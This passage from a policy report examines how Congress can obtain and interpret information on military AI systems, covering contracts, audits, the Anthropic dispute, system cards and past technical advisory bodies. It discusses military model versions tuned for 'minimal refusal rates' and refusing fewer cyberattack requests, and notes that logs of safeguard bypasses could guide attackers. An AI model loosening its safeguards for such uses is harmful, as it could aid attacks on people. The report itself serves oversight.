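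DOD's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for a toolkit with standard contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, so that these terms would be easier to write. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

### The Trade Secrets Act

Even if DOD holds a company's information, officials may hesitate to pass it on. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information unless the law authorizes the disclosure. An employee who violates the act can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

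The act does not settle what Congress may see, because giving information to a committee doing its official work can count as authorized. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee Ashland's confidential estimates of its natural gas reserves. Courts presume that committees will handle confidential material responsibly. A member who asks without a committee's backing is in a weaker position.

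The act also does not stop a company from giving its own secrets to a committee. But it does not force DOD to share anything, so a cautious official can cite it to delay an answer until the department's lawyers have studied the request. A committee can speed this up by asking in writing, explaining why it needs the information, and agreeing to limits on who may read it.

### Other transaction agreements

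DOD's largest early deals with AI developers were awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, announced in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million each (CDAO 2025). GAO identified them as other transaction agreements, which DOD can use for research, prototypes and later production. Most federal procurement rules do not apply to these agreements, so DOD and the company negotiate terms that a normal contract would include by default.

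This flexibility attracts companies that do not want to build special accounting systems or risk their intellectual property for one customer. It could also let DOD ask for more information about a model than a commercial license would give. But an inexperienced negotiator can leave out basic protections, and GAO has warned that these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency.

Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code gives GAO a way in. If payments under a prototype agreement exceed $5 million, it must include a clause letting GAO examine the records of the company and others doing the work. There are several limits:

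- The requirement does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year.
- If the company's only government deals that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the types of records that those deals opened to the government.
- The head of the contracting office can waive the clause in the public interest, but must notify Congress and GAO before signing.
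- GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

The exemption for newcomers matters in AI because DOD is trying to attract firms that have never worked with it. A startup whose first government deal was a $50 million prototype could be exempt from GAO's access, and Congress would not be notified because no waiver would be needed. Large companies are more likely to have had an auditable contract in the previous year. But the statute refers only to "records", so even a company that GAO can audit might dispute whether the term covers a model's test logs.

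A deal can also be too small to require advance notice to the defense committees. In July 2025, section 4022 required 30 days' notice only for prototype projects expected to cost more than $500 million. The four AI agreements could together cost $800 million, but each was well below the threshold.

### GAO's study of 13 AI purchases

GAO's April 2026 study is the most detailed public account of how agencies buy AI. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested it, but not on behalf of a defense committee. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the auditors examined 13 purchases by four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were DOD's: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army project for AI infrastructure and testing, and targeting software for a combat vehicle. The auditors chose these four from a classified list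 of more than 200 AI activities.

The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it does not represent all federal purchases. It also ended five months before DOD's agreements with the four AI developers, which GAO studied in less depth. The report is therefore much more informative about contracting problems than about the commercial language models that DOD now uses.

Vendors sometimes supplied AI that agencies had not asked for. For example, the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but an agency that wrote no requirements for the AI may have no way under the contract to deal with a model that becomes less reliable.

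Maven shows how long such gaps can last. Officials told GAO that DOD had funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. They later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and began adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. Maven's managers also held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff about data rights and still wanted more training afterward. Smaller offices probably struggle with data rights even more than the managers of Maven, DOD's best-known AI program.

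The clearest examples of contracts limiting what the government can learn or share come from disaster relief. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share one model's damage assessments with federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained the rights to do so. In another purchase, they used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the vendor to test the model after the award. A military office that had not bought the right to such testing might be unable to tell Congress whether its model had become worse.

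GAO also obtained pricing that companies usually keep private. One proposal for the Army's combat vehicle included AI license fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually for the fleet. The Army rejected the proposal. GAO could publish these figures without naming the vendor, which suggests that Congress can sometimes get useful commercial information with little harm to the company.

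### The Anthropic dispute

Press reports gave legislators much of their early information about DOD's dispute with Anthropic. Axios reported on February 15, 2026, that DOD was threatening to cut the company off, and on February 24 that Hegseth had given Anthropic until that Friday to accept DOD's terms. Two days later, Common Cause (2026) and two other advocacy groups asked five congressional committees to question Hegseth and obtain documents from DOD and four AI companies. They also wanted regular reports to Congress on the AI used in classified systems.

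Their letter relied heavily on Axios. It also misquoted Directive 3000.09 as requiring "meaningful human control". The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard.

Anthropic refused DOD's terms on February 26. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and DOD designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The lawsuits that followed put more detail on the public record than either side had previously released. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, states that defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir since November 2024. Since March 2025, DOD had also used Claude Gov, a separate version that has different safeguards from the public one and can analyze documents marked Top Secret.

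Much of this came from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives, and DOD did not dispute several important points. Anthropic believed, based on its training and testing of Claude, that the model could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, while Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The order contains little information about performance and no error rates to support either view. A committee could have asked Anthropic for the tests behind its judgment and asked DOD whether it had run its own.

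The California court set aside one designation on August 27, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld DOD's blacklisting on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

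The appeals court's opinion also describes a technical disagreement. DOD worried that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that DOD cannot keep using an old one forever. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the practical question for legislators is whether anyone in DOD tests a new version before it replaces the old one. The same question applies to the companies that took over Anthropic's work.

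### The May agreements and the contracts behind them

On May 1, DOD announced agreements to run AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI (DefenseScoop, 2026). The approval covers networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The press had reported Google's deal earlier that week (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). DOD's press release named the other companies but disclosed hardly any of the terms.

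In a letter to Hegseth on July 6, Warren (2026) complained that DOD had given no details of the contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests from Congress. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked how DOD compares the accuracy of rival models, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. In its announcement, DOD had cited usage as its evidence of success, saying that more than 1.3 million people had used its AI tools in five months.

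Journalists obtained some of the contract text two months later by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers DOD's copies of the contracts. The Intercept received more than 400 heavily redacted pages about the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including later amendments. Only one contract, with OpenAI, reflected the newer work on classified networks. The government had blacked out that contract's entire "System Oversight" section, and the documents released for Google and xAI contained no such section.

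The most useful discovery for Congress was that all four agreements call for the companies to brief DOD on their models' performance. The companies also agreed to help forecast risks from future models. DOD may therefore already have slides or notes on some subjects that legislators ask about, and a committee could request them without approaching the companies.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own products' risks is a conflict of interest. Her objection is strongest when a company reports favorable results. If a company tells DOD that its model often fails at a task, it has little reason to lie, and DOD can at least use the briefing to decide what to test.

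Even the full documents might not show which terms are in force. One of them called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline a military user's request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A committee could resolve this by asking for the signed contract and every amendment to it.

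### NSPM-11

Trump's June 5 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must normally end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

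Legislators could read the memorandum's main text because the White House published it, but sensitive matters were left to a classified annex. Much of the information the memorandum generates also goes to other officials in the executive branch. An agency head can grant an exception to the termination rule for up to a year and must report it within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. New testing methods go to White House officials for review. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress on the exceptions or the testing methods.

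Still, the rule on changes could help oversight. If a company needs approval before it materially alters a model, the government should have a record of the request and the decision. A committee investigating a sudden rise in errors could ask for the list of approved changes and check whether any came shortly before the rise. This would work only if agencies define "materially" broadly enough to cover small adjustments to a model's instructions, which can change its answers a great deal.

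The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. The memorandum also ordered a review, due within 120 days, of how agencies buy AI. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether DOD would coordinate this review with the purchasing guidelines that section 1533 requires on a much slower schedule. Committees may have to compare two sets of rules to learn what DOD demands from its suppliers.

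### Military-tuned models and system cards

According to Vincent, Emil Michael told a small group of reporters at an industry conference that DOD had moved an estimated 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. The move had already exceeded the 180-day limit that DOD's chief information officer set in March. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no measurements, and speed and popularity are poor indicators of how accurately a model identifies targets.

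Some commercial AI models have versions adapted for government use. Legislators who want to know how these versions behave might turn first to system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities, limits and test results. Anyone can read a published system card, and committee staff can discuss it with outside experts. But it normally describes the version sold to the public, not the one adapted for government.

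Suppose a company gives its public model 1,000 requests for help breaking into computer networks. The model refuses 980, so the system card reports a refusal rate of 98%. DOD then orders a version for its own cyber specialists, which refuses only 100 of the same requests. The published figure is still correct for the public model, but it doesn't describe the military version. A committee would want to know which 100 requests the military version still refuses, and whether they include requests for help attacking hospitals.

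Other results may carry over better. If the military version was built from the same underlying model, it probably has similar knowledge of chemistry and similar trouble with long documents, though further training could change both. The surrounding software also affects how useful the model is. One official told Vincent that a task taking 20 minutes with a commercial AI tool at home would take four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. A system card could therefore overstate both what a model can do for DOD and how well its safeguards work there.

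A system card is the company's own summary, even for the public version of a model. *Show Me Your System Cards*, an article by lawyers in Business Law Today, warned companies that gaps between these summaries and their internal findings could become central in lawsuits and regulatory inquiries. Congress could look for the same gaps. It could also require a supplement for each military version, listing what the company changed, which tests it repeated and how the results differed. Because the supplement would build on an existing document, it should cost the company much less than a new report.

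### Letters, testimony, subpoenas and company briefings

Any member can write to DOD or a company, but neither has to give a useful answer. Letters have been a common response to the events of 2026. Besides Warren's letter, Democratic lawmakers sent one raising concerns that DOD's haste to adopt AI may have led to faulty military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. A letter works best when it asks for a specific document, because an evasive reply is then easy to recognize.

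A hearing puts a named person on record, and knowingly giving a committee false testimony can be a crime. Executives can ask to discuss classified or commercially sensitive matters in a closed session. They may not know a model's error rate, so a committee should call the engineer who ran the tests as well as the chief executive.

A committee can subpoena documents or witnesses from a company. The subpoena must serve a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to fund or regulate a military AI system. Trade secrecy does not by itself excuse a company from complying, though committees often negotiate over who may see or copy the documents.

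If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the House or Senate can refer the case for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department may decline to bring charges. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena under a 1978 law. The House has no equivalent statute, although it can authorize a lawsuit. In either case, the model in question could be out of service before the court rules.

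A company doing military work generally needs the government's permission to release classified information. Under Trump's November 2026 order, contractors must also consult the White House about congressional inquiries. Congress can still subpoena a company, but the company could lose its contracts if it complies and face contempt proceedings if it refuses.

Voluntary briefings avoid most of these disputes and can happen within days. A company might show staff unpublished test results if they agree not to keep copies. But the company chooses what to show, and it may not want to embarrass its largest customer. The courts disagree about how much a company risks by speaking out. The California judge found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing DOD in the press. The appeals court concluded that DOD had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Bot Mutiny reported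 that Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept DOD's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier that fears such a designation will be less candid with Congress, whichever court was right.

New legislation could make Congress less dependent on voluntary disclosure. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal that would direct DOD to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The reporting requirements would be more valuable than the guidance if they covered test results and failures.

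### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to limit what they share. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and the company could not get the copy back. Detailed descriptions of training methods could save a rival years of expensive research. NSPM-11 directs agencies to help companies resist malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers.

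Safety information can also be dangerous to share. A log of successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards would help legislators judge the risk, but an attacker could use it as instructions. If test questions leak, developers can train models on them, which makes the scores much less informative. Companies may also fear that legislators will publish a damaging result without its context. If that happened often, engineers might put less in writing.

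The arguments for confidentiality are strongest for weights, training methods and working attacks. They are much weaker for error rates, test conditions, the number of serious incidents and the differences between a military model and its public version. Disclosing that a model omitted a critical warning from 14 of 500 intelligence summaries, for example, would be very informative to a legislator and of little use to a competitor. Companies also have a less respectable reason to keep such figures private, since poor results can reduce their sales.

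### Confidential outside review

Outside reviewers are a possible compromise because they can examine confidential evidence and publish only their conclusions. Suppose a company lets an independent laboratory study its private tests of a model that summarizes intelligence reports for DOD. The laboratory concludes that the newest version omits important warnings twice as often as the previous one, probably because of a change in training. Before publication, the company removes most of the test data because it could help competitors.

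Readers would know the laboratory's estimate and its view of the cause, but they could not check much of the reasoning. Another specialist might have interpreted the same data differently or noticed something the laboratory missed.

Congress would still learn more from the redacted report than from the company's word alone. If the company had told DOD that the new version was as reliable as the old one, Congress would not see the internal evidence, but it would learn that an independent reader of that evidence disagreed.

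Such a review would need a firm legal basis, because a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. DOD could write the reviewer's access into the contract. Congress could require that the defense committees receive the full report and the public a redacted one, as GAO already does with its restricted reports. Committees could also ask the reviewers in closed session which redacted evidence had most affected their conclusions.

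## Technical expertise inside the legislature

A committee that obtains an AI system's test results still has to interpret them. Suppose DOD reports that the old version of a detector missed 12 of 200 launchers and the new version missed 8 of 200. The new version looks a third better, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 6% to 4%, testers would have to show each version nearly 1,900 launchers. Someone trained in statistics would notice this problem quickly, but a member without that training might miss it, even with access to every program.

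Legislators can't all become specialists, so they rely on other people to interpret technical material. How useful those people are depends on whether they can see the evidence and on who employs them.

### Who interprets technical material for Congress

| Source of expertise | Can it work on classified AI programs? | Whom does it answer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Yes, with clearances and access to the program | The committee's chair or ranking member |
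| Fellows | Sometimes, but a clearance may arrive late in a short placement | The office that hosts them, though an outside body usually pays |
| Congressional Research Service | Only to a small extent, since it relies mostly on public sources | The Library of Congress; it serves every member |
| GAO's science and technology team | Yes, with clearances, but its access to intelligence programs is weak | The comptroller general |
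| National Academies | Yes, if the panel has clearances and the agency cooperates | Their own governing bodies, though the agency often pays |
| Temporary commissions | Yes, if members and staff get clearances | The officials and congressional leaders who appoint the members |

Committee aides are closest to the decisions, because they draft the questions and the bills. Most cover many programs and have no technical training, and a chair who likes a program may not welcome an aide's criticism of it. Limits on clearances further reduce the number of aides who can assess classified programs. There appears to be no public count of congressional aides who have both a high clearance and training in machine learning.

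Fellows provide some of the missing technical expertise. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and a newer program, TechCongress, places technologists. A typical fellowship lasts about a year, so a fellow who needs a new clearance could spend much of it waiting. Military officers who come as fellows usually have clearances already, but they return to the service whose programs they helped oversee.

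The Congressional Research Service answers questions from any member in confidence and does not recommend policies. Its analysts can explain what Directive 3000.09 requires or how a neural network learns, but they are much less able to check the error rate of a secret system.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that assemble panels of outside experts. Congress can direct DOD to commission a study from them, and a panel with clearances can write a classified report. The panel then disbands, and its members have no duty to explain later versions of the software. GAO can also call on the Academies, and told a House committee in 2024 that it had kept a standing contract with them for more than a decade.

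Temporary commissions have the same weakness. Congress created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that autumn, before the current generation of chatbots appeared. Several commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, all of which sell technology to the government. They knew the subject well, but their employers stood to gain if DOD bought more AI.

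### GAO's science and technology team

GAO has the largest group of scientists working for Congress. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 156 in September 2023, and GAO expected 175 in 2025. The staff held more than 100 advanced degrees, including 42 doctorates, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Fifteen people worked in its Innovation Lab, which builds data tools and wrote the framework for auditing AI.

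The team gives members technical advice, sometimes within 24 hours. It also writes two-page summaries and longer technology assessments, which explain how a technology works and set out policy options. According to the GAO report, the team provided more than 90 quick consultations in 2024 and produced 32 assessments since 2019.

Little of this work concerns military AI. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished or continuing assessments. Eight have AI in their titles, on subjects such as drug development, storms and floods, and cybersecurity. None of the 44 titles refers to AI in weapons or targeting. GAO's defense auditors cover military AI, and they can borrow the team's specialists. But a committee that wants a technical assessment of targeting software, rather than an audit of how DOD manages it, would probably have to ask for one.

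GAO as a whole is shrinking. Orice Williams Brown, the acting comptroller general, requested money for 3,210 full-time positions in fiscal year 2027, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Almost 200 employees had left, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*, and Brown warned that audits might take longer to start. Brown's written testimony gave no headcount for the science team, so it is unclear whether it ever reached 175.

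### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a single committee both expert staff and a strong right to information. In 1946 it put the country's nuclear program under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each chamber and, unlike other permanent joint committees of modern times, could write and report bills.

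The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to DOD's work on atomic energy and required every other agency to provide any information on the subject that the committee requested. The committee could also classify information that originated within the committee.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff at a time when Congress limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. One group of staff handled military matters and another handled civilian ones, and the committee set their pay. It could also borrow people and facilities from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency it oversaw. This brought in expertise that Congress could not have hired, but it made the committee depend on the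 commission's staff to judge the commission's work.

The committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. From 1951 the commission had to submit any plan to share secret atomic data with another country to the committee, then wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later applied similar waiting periods to some contracts and to decisions about classifying nuclear information. The committee seldom had to block anything, because officials usually settled disagreements with it beforehand.

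Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much more the joint committee's members knew than their colleagues. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years when he joined the joint committee in 1971, and only then learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, where they were and how DOD bought them. He had sought the seat because the military would not tell a Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons abroad.

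The arrangement that informed Symington had left other members of Congress with little basis for challenging the committee's advice, because the committee kept its secrets from them. When the committee was united, they nearly always followed its lead. The House and Senate usually received one agreed bill, so they had fewer alternatives to compare than if two committees had worked separately.

The committee's right to information also depended on its willingness to fight for it. In the mid-1950s Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld some information because he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. Senator Clinton Anderson led the opposition, and Strauss turned down another term in 1958. The committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after McCone gave assurances about how the commission would work with the committee.

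#### The charge of advocacy

The committee used its knowledge mainly to promote nuclear technology. Davis's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), an earlier version of the same history, cites one scholar who credited the committee for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and for saving the first nuclear submarine from opponents in the Navy. A more skeptical committee might have done less for either project.

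By the 1970s the committee's enthusiasm had become a liability. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the commission and DOD, and by how much Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, influenced it. Another member, Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear power industry.

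Common Cause was a critic, but the two members had seen the relationship from inside, and scholars who admired the committee's power also stressed its sense of mission. The committee's members agreed on their goal from the start. Full information helped them pursue it more effectively, and nothing in the committee's design required anyone to argue against it. A new committee on military AI could also leave its goal unchallenged if all its members joined because they wanted faster adoption.

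Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in August 1977, three years after voting to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the U.S. Code provisions titled *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the committee's files went to the ordinary committees with jurisdiction over each subject, and the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the duty to keep Congress informed.

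The 9/11 Commission suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the intelligence committees already had the same right to information, yet the 9/11 Commission had called their oversight dysfunctional. The right was evidently not enough without members who would use it. The waiting periods would also be weaker today, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress block executive decisions without passing a law.

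### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study technology for all its committees, but gave it no power over policy. Six senators and six representatives, divided evenly between the parties, governed the office. By 1984 it had about 145 permanent staff, around 100 of them scientists, engineers, physicians and lawyers. A full report took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. An advisory panel critiqued the drafts, and as many as 100 outside reviewers might read them.

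Some of its work used classified information. Its most disputed studies concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's program to develop partly space-based defenses against nuclear missiles.

#### The 1984 paper

OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, to examine whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could stop a missile attack. Two senators, one from each party, asked for the results before a hearing. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), Carter judged the chance that such a defense would succeed too remote to be the basis of national policy.

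DOD demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside experts to review the paper and DOD's criticisms. They advised against withdrawing it, and Gibbons kept it in print.

The fullest attack came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984). Warner's first main charge was bias. He described all three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defense, but gave evidence for only one, Charles Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. His second charge, about procedure, was better supported. Because this was a background paper and cost $29,700, just under the director's $30,000 spending limit, OTA's board did not have to approve it, yet readers took it for the office's official view.

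The second charge was that the paper had revealed secrets. Carter and an OTA manager had higher clearances than nearly all congressional staff, and Carter had received a briefing on a secret X-ray laser. They showed a draft to an Army missile defense office, which warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to two other organizations. According to Warner, they published it without formal clearance from either organization. A scientist at the laboratory developing the laser complained that the paper disclosed protected ideas.

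Nobody publicly proved a leak. DOD was reportedly reluctant to request an FBI investigation because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages. The episode still exposed a weakness, and OTA and DOD began to draft a standard procedure for checking such papers. An office that handles secrets needs clear publication rules to protect the country and to prevent opponents from using a careless release to discredit a sound analysis.

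#### The 1988 report

A 1985 law ordered the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to write a classified study of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), with an unclassified version. Lawmakers specifically asked whether anyone could produce the software. The advisory panel included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had quit an SDI panel over doubts about the software, and executives from the defense contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. One panel member had become SDI's chief scientist by the time the report came out.

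In *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, defined as a loss of at least 90% of performance, the first time the missile defense system fought a real war. It reasoned that large software systems become dependable through use and repair, as the long-distance telephone network had over years of operation. Missile defense software would be more complex than any existing system, and engineers could not rehearse a full nuclear attack. The first realistic test would be an actual attack, after which they might have no chance to fix the software.

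SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate tests were possible, noting that the military had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis defense system without complete tests. OTA printed this reply beside its own finding so members could judge both. The comparison with Aegis is only partly convincing, because OTA thought Aegis differed significantly from a nationwide missile defense. But OTA based its probability on judgment rather than measurement, and the United States never built the full system that would have shown which side was right.

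In its report, OTA also told Congress that SDI's planners assumed American technology would stay ahead, and that neither they nor their contractors had seriously examined what would happen if both superpowers had similar defenses in space. OTA thought each side might then gain a great deal by striking first, a possibility SDI's own briefers had little reason to raise.

Congress received the classified version of OTA's report at the end of August 1987. The public version appeared in May 1988, after DOD had spent months deciding what OTA could release. DOD withheld the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. OTA objected that they contained no detail useful to an adversary. It published their tables of contents and summarized their main conclusions elsewhere in the report.

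The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. OTA had meant a probability "large enough to take seriously", which could be well under half. A member who read only the newspaper would have seen a stronger claim than the experts had made.

#### Closure

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and promised to shrink Congress's budget. They ended OTA's funding in 1995 but did not repeal the law that created it. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames Newt Gingrich, then the speaker of the House. Critics at the time argued that OTA's reports took too long and that other organizations could do the work.

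The missile defense dispute may have lost the office some Republican support. In March 1984 Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on OTA's board, had warned that studies of such partisan subjects could lead to the office's destruction. But more than a decade passed before the closure, and Congress also cut GAO and its own committee staff in the mid-1990s. OTA was easy to cut because few members depended on it from week to week.

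### The House AI task force

The House returned to the problem of expertise in 2024, when its leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI. The task force's 273-page report, published that December, recommended "robust oversight" of DOD's policies on autonomous weapons, led by the House Armed Services Committee through briefings, hearings and letters. It also recommended more AI training for DOD staff and more international cooperation, according to The Washington Times (2024). The task force wanted the committee to hear from people outside government as well as officials, and acknowledged that members and staff varied in how well they understood AI.

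The recommendations were not binding, and the task force ended with the 118th Congress in January 2025. Some later laws are consistent with them, including the FY2026 requirement that DOD report waivers of Directive 3000.09. This is weak evidence that the task force influenced Congress, which had begun adding such reporting requirements before the task force published its report. Under these requirements, Congress also receives more information without gaining anyone to interpret it. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican co-chair, has since turned to that lack of expertise.

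### The case for a new technical office

On October 29, 2026, Obernolte and four Democrats introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year, as Will reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). Earlier bills to revive OTA failed, and this one must pass by January 3.

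In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors argue that Congress needs independent experts on subjects such as AI and cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) adds that members should not have to rely on salespeople to explain a technology's risks. This argument applies strongly to military AI, because DOD promotes the systems and the companies hold much of the evidence.

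Opponents of a new office can point to GAO. Persons, while GAO's chief scientist, defended his team against critics of Congress's technical capacity and described its help with AI and other new technologies. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises the government on management, found gaps in four of the six kinds of technical support it examined. It recommended that Congress strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service and add a small advisory office instead of creating a full new agency. By its own assessment, GAO has since substantially closed the gaps, but its count of consultations doesn't show whether members understood the answers.

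Money is another difficulty, because the bill specifies no budget and supporters' most recent request was for $6 million a year. OTA received $15.55 million for fiscal year 1985, or more than $45 million in today's money. If each employee cost $200,000 in salary, benefits and office space, $6 million would pay for 30 people. They would have to cover every technology that interests Congress, so perhaps two or three would work on AI.

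A small office could still be useful if members brought it specific questions, but they may not. GAO reported that it received little more than a dozen requests for technical help with AI bills, hearings and questions in 2023, although 535 members could have asked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a revived office will last only if members keep returning to it. The two-week deadline should help bring them back, and it addresses the old complaint about slow reports. But two weeks would be too short for anything like OTA's study of missile defense software, so the office would also need to do some longer work.

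The bill's staffing plan could be a problem for military AI. An engineer on leave for a year might have to wait months for a clearance, and one who planned to return to an AI company might hesitate to criticize a future customer. A few permanent specialists with clearances would avoid both problems. They would also need a legal right to DOD's test data, just as Christle needed the A-12's cost reports. The 1954 atomic energy law is a precedent because it obliged every agency to provide what the committee requested. Congress could give the new office a similar right and require approval of its studies by a board like OTA's, with equal numbers from each party.

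## How parliaments outside the United States are informed

Some other legislatures have powers that Congress lacks. In Norway, parliament elects a committee whose technical staff can search the intelligence services' computers directly, though the committee has no authority over weapons. In Germany, a parliamentary committee votes on every large weapons contract before the defense ministry signs it, but it has no engineers to test the weapons.

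The gap is wider in Britain and Canada. The committees that oversee weapons there depend largely on what ministers choose to tell them, and the bodies with the best access to secrets oversee intelligence instead.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Access to secrets | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Defence Committee (UK) | Members of Parliament | Whatever ministers agree to share | Armed forces, including weapons |
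| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Legal right, with exceptions | Intelligence and security |
| Budget committee (Germany) | Party groups in parliament | Contract papers, under parliament's secrecy rules | Federal spending, including weapons |
| Committee of Parliamentarians (Canada) | Prime minister | Legal right, with exceptions | National security and intelligence |
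| Review agency (Canada) | Government, on the prime minister's recommendation | Legal right, except cabinet secrets | National security and intelligence |
| EOS Committee (Norway) | Parliament | Legal right, including direct inspection | Intelligence and security |

### Britain's Defence Committee

The House of Commons Defence Committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the Ministry of Defence. Members of Parliament elect its chair, and each party elects its share of the other members, so ministers cannot remove a member for criticising them.

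A UK parliamentary committee can send for people and papers, but no law entitles it to see secret papers. Officials who deal with committees follow the Osmotherly rules, which the government writes itself. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants*, the rules' central principle is that officials should be "as helpful as possible" to committees, though ministers decide how much help officials can give. When the Ministry of Defence does share classified papers, members traditionally read them in a meeting or in the committee's office and leave them there.

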